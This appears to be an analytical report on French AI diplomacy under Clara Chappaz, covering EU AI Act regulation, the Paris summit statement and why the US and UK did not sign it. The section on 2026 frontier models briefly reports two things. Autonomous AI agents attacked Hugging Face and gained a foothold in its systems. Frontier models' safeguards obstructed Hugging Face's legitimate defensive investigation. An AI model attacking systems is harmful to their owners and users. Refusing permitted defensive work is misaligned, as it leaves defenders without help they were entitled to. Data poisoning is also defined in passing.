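Official interest in safety grew toward the end of 2026. Macron invited researchers and industrialists to a meeting on AI safety at the Élysée on 9 November, according to Intelligence Online's *Raout élyséen sur la sécurité de l'intelligence artificielle* (2026). On 7 December, the national institute released its first batch of work. Boursorama's *La France avance ses pions dans la sécurité de l'IA* (2026) describes France as far behind the United States and China in building models and trying to gain influence through safety instead. These developments give some support to Chappaz's decision to start with a network, but the institute's first work came 22 months after it opened.

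### Regulating uses

Chappaz told Saint-Paul that technology is neither good nor bad and that what matters is how people use it, a principle she returned to several times. She said that France had always wanted the EU AI Act to regulate uses and that the Act did so. She promised to apply it in a balanced way that favored innovation.

Regulating AI by its use is sensible for many products. The same language model can draft a birthday message or rank job applicants, and only the ranking can keep someone from getting a job. Imposing the same rules on both would be wasteful. Under a use-based law, the heavy duties fall on employers and suppliers who choose the risky application, and regulators can identify them and inspect what they do.

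The approach works less well when the danger comes from what a model can do. Suppose a model can guide an amateur through making a biological weapon. The amateur will not register this use or fill in a risk assessment, and punishing him afterward will not undo the harm. If the developer has released the model for anyone to download, nobody can recall the copies. The best time to act is before release, when the developer can test the model, add safeguards or decide not to publish it. The approach suits loss of control even less, because there may be no malicious user. MacCarthy, who was happy to see existential risk leave the agenda, also writes that the risks of weapons and cyberattacks "have to be managed at the model level".

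Chappaz's description of the AI Act was also incomplete. The law, which the EU adopted in 2024, sorts uses by risk but also has separate rules for general-purpose models. It presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The maker of such a model must test it, reduce the risks, protect it against theft and report serious incidents, however customers use it. These duties began to apply in August 2025, five months after the hearing. Campos and Touzet, who were mostly critical of the summit, saw promise in early drafts of the code of practice that explains how to comply.

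During the negotiations, the French government and Mistral AI had both lobbied for softer rules. Chappaz's account is closer to the law France wanted than to the law that passed. It also fits poorly with her answer about INESIA, whose members she expected to evaluate models, because there would be less reason to evaluate models if only their uses mattered.

She said more about the dangers of AI before the defense committee on 26 March. The Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu Commission de la défense nationale et des forces armées* (2025) records her concern about opaque algorithms, fake videos and voices, dependence on foreign technology, and data poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts a model's training data. She also answered the criticism that Europe regulates while others innovate, saying that Europeans could be proud of having banned certain practices.

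But she did not mention INESIA or loss of control. When Marie Récalde, a Socialist deputy, asked whether France was allowing itself to develop lethal autonomous weapons, Chappaz cited the AI Act's banned and high-risk categories and said that each member state sets its own policy within that framework. The Act exempts systems built exclusively for military purposes, so it could not settle Récalde's question.

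### Frontier models in 2026

By the spring of 2026, the cyber risks of frontier models no longer looked remote. In April, Anthropic's Mythos model showed that AI could quickly find security flaws in all kinds of software. In a paper published in May, Campus Cyber (2026), the French cybersecurity hub where ANSSI had held its summit exercise, concluded that the spread of such models from the laboratory to the market created a systemic risk for every cyber defense system. It warned against panic but also against underestimating where AI was heading.

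On 20 July, the head of the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, gave a United Nations meeting a more direct example. Hugging Face, the platform for sharing AI models, had reported four days earlier that autonomous AI agents had attacked it and gained a foothold in its systems. His account appears in the automatic transcript of the United Nations' *Navigating the Challenges of AI in Cyberspace* (2026).

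Part of the story supports Chappaz's side. Hugging Face wanted to use frontier models to investigate the attack, but their safeguards hindered the investigation, so it turned to an openly available model, apparently from China. Restrictions on a model can stop defenders as well as attackers, since both need to know where the weaknesses are. This is a good reason to consider uses as well as capabilities, and to want open models that don't depend on an American company's permission, but it doesn't justify leaving the models themselves unexamined.

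Chappaz, by then France's ambassador for AI, had opened the same meeting. She spoke of a growing imbalance between attack and defense, and said the response to frontier models "cannot be national fallback", meaning that countries should not each turn to their own solutions. She cited the Paris summit as an example of the cooperation she wanted. But the first danger she described was that someone else could, from one hour to the next, switch off the AI systems a country relies on.

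She had expressed similar priorities a few weeks earlier in an interview with Fondation France-Asie. The safeguards she called urgent were protection for minors and measures against disinformation. She cited a promise by thirteen leading AI developers as a concrete result of the New Delhi summit. They had promised to publish data on how people use their models and to test the models in underrepresented languages. She did not mention the Seoul commitments.

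## Why did the United States and United Kingdom not sign, and what did she say about it?

Neither the United States nor the United Kingdom signed the Paris statement on 11 February 2025, though both had signed similar declarations at the earlier summits. Britain had started the summit series, and most of the leading AI companies are American. The press paid more attention to the two countries' refusal than to the signatories, and five weeks later the foreign affairs committee asked Chappaz to explain it.

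### What the signatories agreed to

In its *End of written procedure* (2025), the Council of the European Union, where member states' governments meet, classed the Paris statement as a non-binding instrument. On 6 February, all the delegations voted to let the European Commission endorse it for the Union. Only Italy added a reservation, saying it would decide later whether to join the planned public-interest AI platform because it did not yet have enough details.

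Besides wider access and safe, trustworthy AI, the signatories' priorities are innovation without market concentration, good effects on jobs, environmental sustainability, and international cooperation on governance. They also list projects already under way. Nine countries, including France, India, Germany, Kenya and Nigeria, had founded the public-interest platform. The International Energy Agency would host an observatory on AI's energy use, and a network of other observatories would study AI's effects on work. The signatories reaffirmed their support for a United Nations dialogue on AI governance and an independent scientific panel. The statement places no obligations on companies, and a footnote limits it to civil uses of AI.

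A draft from a few days earlier, dated 7 February and included in the Council of the European Union's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), is almost identical to the final version. In the draft, the signatories had "worked towards a mapping" of AI governance, whereas in the final text they only took note of discussions in other forums. "Inclusive" and "sustainable" stayed in the title. If American or British officials asked for major changes after 7 February, they did not get them.

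### How many signed?

The Élysée's official French text, *Déclaration sur une intelligence artificielle durable et inclusive pour la population* (2025), lists 60 signatories: 58 states, the European Union and the African Union Commission. The signatories include China, India, Japan, Brazil, Canada and every EU member state. The English version published by the Prime Minister of Canada has the same list.

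Other counts run from 57 to 64. The lowest probably comes from an early list, which Digital Watch's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025) reproduces. That list has 58 entries for countries, but Estonia appears twice and Cambodia is missing, so it names only 57 states. The Brussels Times' *58 countries, excluding the United States, agree on open, ethical AI* (2025) correctly gives 58 states. AL24 News' *61 Countries Sign Declaration on AI at Paris Summit* (2025) attributes its count of 61 countries to the Élysée, while CSIS uses 61 for "countries and regional blocs" together. The Élysée had said that more countries might sign in the hours after the summit, so the difference may be one country that signed late, but neither source names one.

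In May 2025, the French foreign ministry's *L'intelligence artificielle* (2025) counted 64 "countries and international organizations". Digital Watch's list also contains 15 institutions, from the UN to Hugging Face. The ministry may have reached 64 by adding the UN, UNESCO, the OECD and the Council of Europe to the official 60.

At Chappaz's hearing, Céline Calvez, a deputy from Macron's party, put the number of signatories even higher, at more than 100 countries. Calvez had probably confused the signatories with the countries that sent participants, but Chappaz did not correct her.

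### The American refusal

JD Vance represented the United States on his first trip abroad as vice president. A photograph in the Dayton Daily News' *JD Vance rails against 'excessive regulation' of AI at Paris summit* (2025) shows Chappaz and the French foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, welcoming him at the Grand Palais.

Vance said he came to talk about "AI opportunity", not AI safety, according to the transcript in Roll Call's *Remarks* (2025). He wanted American AI to remain the world's "gold standard" and to create jobs for American workers. He warned that "excessive regulation" could "kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off", and said AI must stay free of ideological bias and censorship.

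Most of his complaints about regulation were about existing European laws. He criticized the Digital Services Act (DSA), which governs how online platforms deal with illegal content and disinformation, for "policing so-called misinformation". He said that the GDPR, the EU's privacy law, burdened small companies with endless legal costs. He added that America "cannot and will not accept" foreign governments "tightening the screws" on American technology companies.

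The Irish Examiner's *US and UK refuse to sign Paris summit declaration on 'inclusive' AI* reports that Vance also warned against buying technology from authoritarian governments while China's vice-premier, Zhang Guoqing, sat a few yards away. Vance left before the European Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, gave the next speech.

Hallam (2025), in *US, UK decline to sign Paris AI summit declaration*, uses Vance's speech to explain the American refusal, but the speech explains it only in part. The signatories acknowledge the EU's work on AI, along with that of the UN, the African Union and several other bodies, but do not promise to copy it, so a government could sign the statement and still oppose the DSA.

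The reported objections to the draft fit the text better. Unique Tokens' *US and UK refuse to sign summit declaration on AI*, a repost of a Financial Times article, cites an official from a signatory country who was present for the talks and said that language about multilateralism had put the Americans off. heise online's *AI summit in Paris* cites a Politico report that the Americans objected to the calls for "sustainable" and "inclusive" AI. CSIS says they also objected to the references to diversity. These accounts are secondhand, and the one official quoted was not American.

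They are still believable, because the Trump administration opposed diversity policies and distrusted international bodies, and the statement was full of language about both. Tasioulas and his colleagues suggest in the University of Oxford's *Expert Comment* that some may see even "inclusive" and "international frameworks" as the ideological bias that Vance had attacked. Torchio reports that the delegation also opposed any mention of existential risk. The final text contains none, so if the report is accurate, leaving the subject out did not win an American signature.

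### The British refusal

The British government said it "agreed with much of" the statement. But it felt the text lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did not sufficiently address "harder questions around national security", according to the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*.

The first complaint is fair, because the signatories want to coordinate existing efforts and avoid duplication but do not say which body should do what. The second is harder to interpret. The footnote about civil uses follows "the approach of previous Summits". Britain had hosted one of them, so its officials can hardly have expected a section on military AI. They may have meant the danger of criminals or hostile states misusing civilian models. Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute days later, which suggests the concern was real.

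Many people suspected that Britain was simply following the United States, but Prime Minister Keir Starmer's office denied it. "This isn't about the US, this is about our own national interest," a spokesperson said. In another statement, Downing Street said it was "not aware of the US reasons or position" on the text. That is hard to fully believe, since Vance had just spent 15 minutes on stage describing the American position on AI, even if he had not gone through the draft line by line.

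There were other reasons to doubt the British government's official explanation that the declaration was too vague. Heise online mentions reports that the government saw little point in a joint declaration without the United States, the leading AI nation, and did not want to oppose Washington. A person close to the government told the Financial Times that the wording was "too restrictive", which is nearly the opposite complaint. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, found it hard to tell what in the text the government disagreed with.

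British reactions were split. Andrew Dudfield of the fact-checking charity Full Fact thought the refusal risked "undercutting" the country's credibility on safe and ethical AI. UKAI, a trade body for AI businesses, cautiously welcomed the decision. Its chief executive, Tim Flagg, questioned how to balance environmental responsibility with the industry's need for more energy, and wanted to keep opportunities to work closely with American partners.

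The British government itself probably did not object on energy grounds, however, because it joined the summit's Coalition for Sustainable AI. It also backed a statement on cybersecurity. These choices support its claim that it had not simply copied the United States, and show that it was willing to work with France on narrower subjects.

### Could France have won either of them over?

The United States reportedly disliked the commitments to international governance, while the United Kingdom said it wanted them to be clearer. Satisfying both in one text would have been difficult.

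The summit's emphasis on innovation had already brought it much closer to the American position. Vance said he liked the "deregulatory flavor" of many conversations there, and CSIS thought the Trump administration clearly agreed with Macron's shift from risks to investment. The United States still did not sign. To get its signature, France would probably have had to remove "inclusive" and "sustainable" from the title and cut much of the language about the UN. But that language was there for the countries without AI companies, and Chappaz had made their inclusion a central argument for the summit, so removing it would have undermined much of her defense.

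More investment would not have addressed Britain's complaint either. A paragraph on testing models for their ability to help with weapons or cyberattacks might have. Governments could also have agreed on what to do with the safety frameworks that companies had promised at Seoul. Safety researchers wanted much the same things, and Britain had obtained joint work on testing at Bletchley. These additions might still not have changed Britain's decision, because its stated reasons were probably genuine but incomplete. Governments often sign vague statements that they mostly agree with. If Britain was unwilling to sign without the United States, changing the text would not have helped.

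### "A success from a diplomatic point of view"

Laetitia Saint-Paul, who chaired the hearing of 18 March 2025, thought the United States had refused to sign because it wanted to keep its lead at any cost, and the United Kingdom because it wanted to leave itself room to progress. She said the refusals had somewhat weakened the statement. She asked Chappaz for her analysis and whether reluctant countries might change their minds within a few months or years.

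Chappaz did not analyze why the two countries had not signed. She said that Britain had been heavily involved in the preparatory work, relations were very good and dialogue was continuing, according to the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 44* (2025). She called Paris only a first step and said France hoped to win Britain over. She expressed no such hope about the United States. Even without the two signatures, she said, France could be pleased with the summit's diplomatic success because it had brought international actors together around values that combined technological performance with ethics.

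Chappaz meant her point about the preparatory work to reassure the deputies, but it also makes the refusal look worse for France. Britain had helped with the preparations, so it knew the text, but it still did not want to sign.

She was firmer about Vance, whose speech Arnaud Le Gall had described as part of an ideological war against Europe. Chappaz replied that a company that wants to grow in Europe must follow European rules. She especially defended the DSA, saying that it makes platforms answer for illegal content and does not decide whether content is good or bad. This responded directly to the charge of censorship but did not settle it. She also said that the law requires platforms to fight disinformation, which was the part Vance objected to.

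Hallam reports that Macron had given a similar answer at the summit. He favored cutting red tape but thought people would reject AI without rules to make it trustworthy. He and Chappaz both wanted lighter regulation, but by their own choice and not on American orders.

Chappaz described the statement inaccurately. She told deputies that it aimed to "encadrer" (regulate or set limits on) the use of algorithms in sensitive fields. The text does not use the word "algorithm" or list sensitive fields such as policing or hiring. The signatories call for reflection on human rights, consumer protection and intellectual property, and they promise to keep addressing AI's risks to the integrity of information, but they set no limits on anyone's use of AI. Her description would fit the EU AI Act much better. She may have been summarizing loosely, but she made a vague statement sound like the beginning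 of regulation.

Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde, who directs the technology center at Ifri, a French foreign policy think tank, judged the diplomacy much more harshly. She called the missing signatures "a slap in the face for French diplomacy" in Coffey's *AI showcase pays off for France, but US tech scepticism endures*. The American refusal did not surprise her, because "inclusive and sustainable AI" was not among the administration's priorities. The British refusal surprised her more, since the Bletchley Declaration had been broadly similar. She said the Élysée had wanted an alliance of democracies behind an approach to AI based on human rights.

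Chappaz judged the summit by how many countries joined, while de Roucy-Rochegonde looked at which ones did. Chappaz has a case, since getting 58 states as different as China, Ukraine and Rwanda to agree on a text is an achievement, even if vague wording made it easier. But she also told the committee that the aim had been to build "true global governance" of AI. By that standard, the lack of an American signature was a serious failure, because the United States has more power over the leading companies than any other government. De Roucy-Rochegonde's verdict is more accurate on this point.

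French officials also defended the summit by playing down the statement's value once the refusals were known, according to Heise online. Mike Bracken, a partner at the consultancy Public Digital, made the same argument more convincingly in Computer Weekly's *AI Action Summit*. He thought Current AI and the Coalition for Sustainable AI were far more important because institutions and money outlast "statements and handshakes and warm words". Britain's membership of the coalition gives this argument some support. Chappaz could have made this argument at the hearing, but she presented the statement as one of the summit's main achievements.

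### From Paris to New Delhi

Neither country seems to have signed the Paris statement in the following months. In May 2025, the foreign ministry counted 64 signatories and named China, India, Canada and Brazil as examples. It would surely have mentioned Britain or the United States if either had joined. By then, some European officials had told CSIS that they were considering asking for an end to the summits so that governments could concentrate on the UN and other existing bodies.

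The summits continued anyway, and India hosted the next one in New Delhi in February 2026. Chappaz discussed it a few months later, as France's ambassador, in her interview with Fondation France-Asie. She described a "global power struggle" between the few states and companies that control AI and the rest of the world, and said the question in New Delhi was who would write the rules. She did not discuss the summit's declaration or say whether the Americans and British had endorsed it.

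She emphasized the thirteen developers' promise on usage data and language testing. "States acting together can influence private-sector actors," she said. Such influence is a more practical test of diplomacy than the number of signatures on a statement. She did not name the developers, but a list of the leading ones would almost certainly include American companies, so France and India may have obtained a little of the cooperation from them that the US government had refused in Paris. The promises were modest, though, and a company can publish usage data without giving up any control over its models.

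She also pointed to a research center for AI and health that France and India had opened in Delhi, and to a partnership between Current AI and the Japanese company Sakana AI. She presented these projects as part of a "third path", her earlier "third way" now built with Asian and other partners. In March 2025 she had still hoped to bring Britain over to France's side. The 2026 interview was about Asia, so it is not surprising that she did not mention Britain again.

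Chappaz was cautious about China, even though both France and China had signed the Paris statement. She called China both a partner and a competitor, and said France was protecting its critical assets. But she thought dialogue had to continue because AI governance required "all major powers to be at the table". The United States also attended the summit, where its vice president explained why he disagreed.
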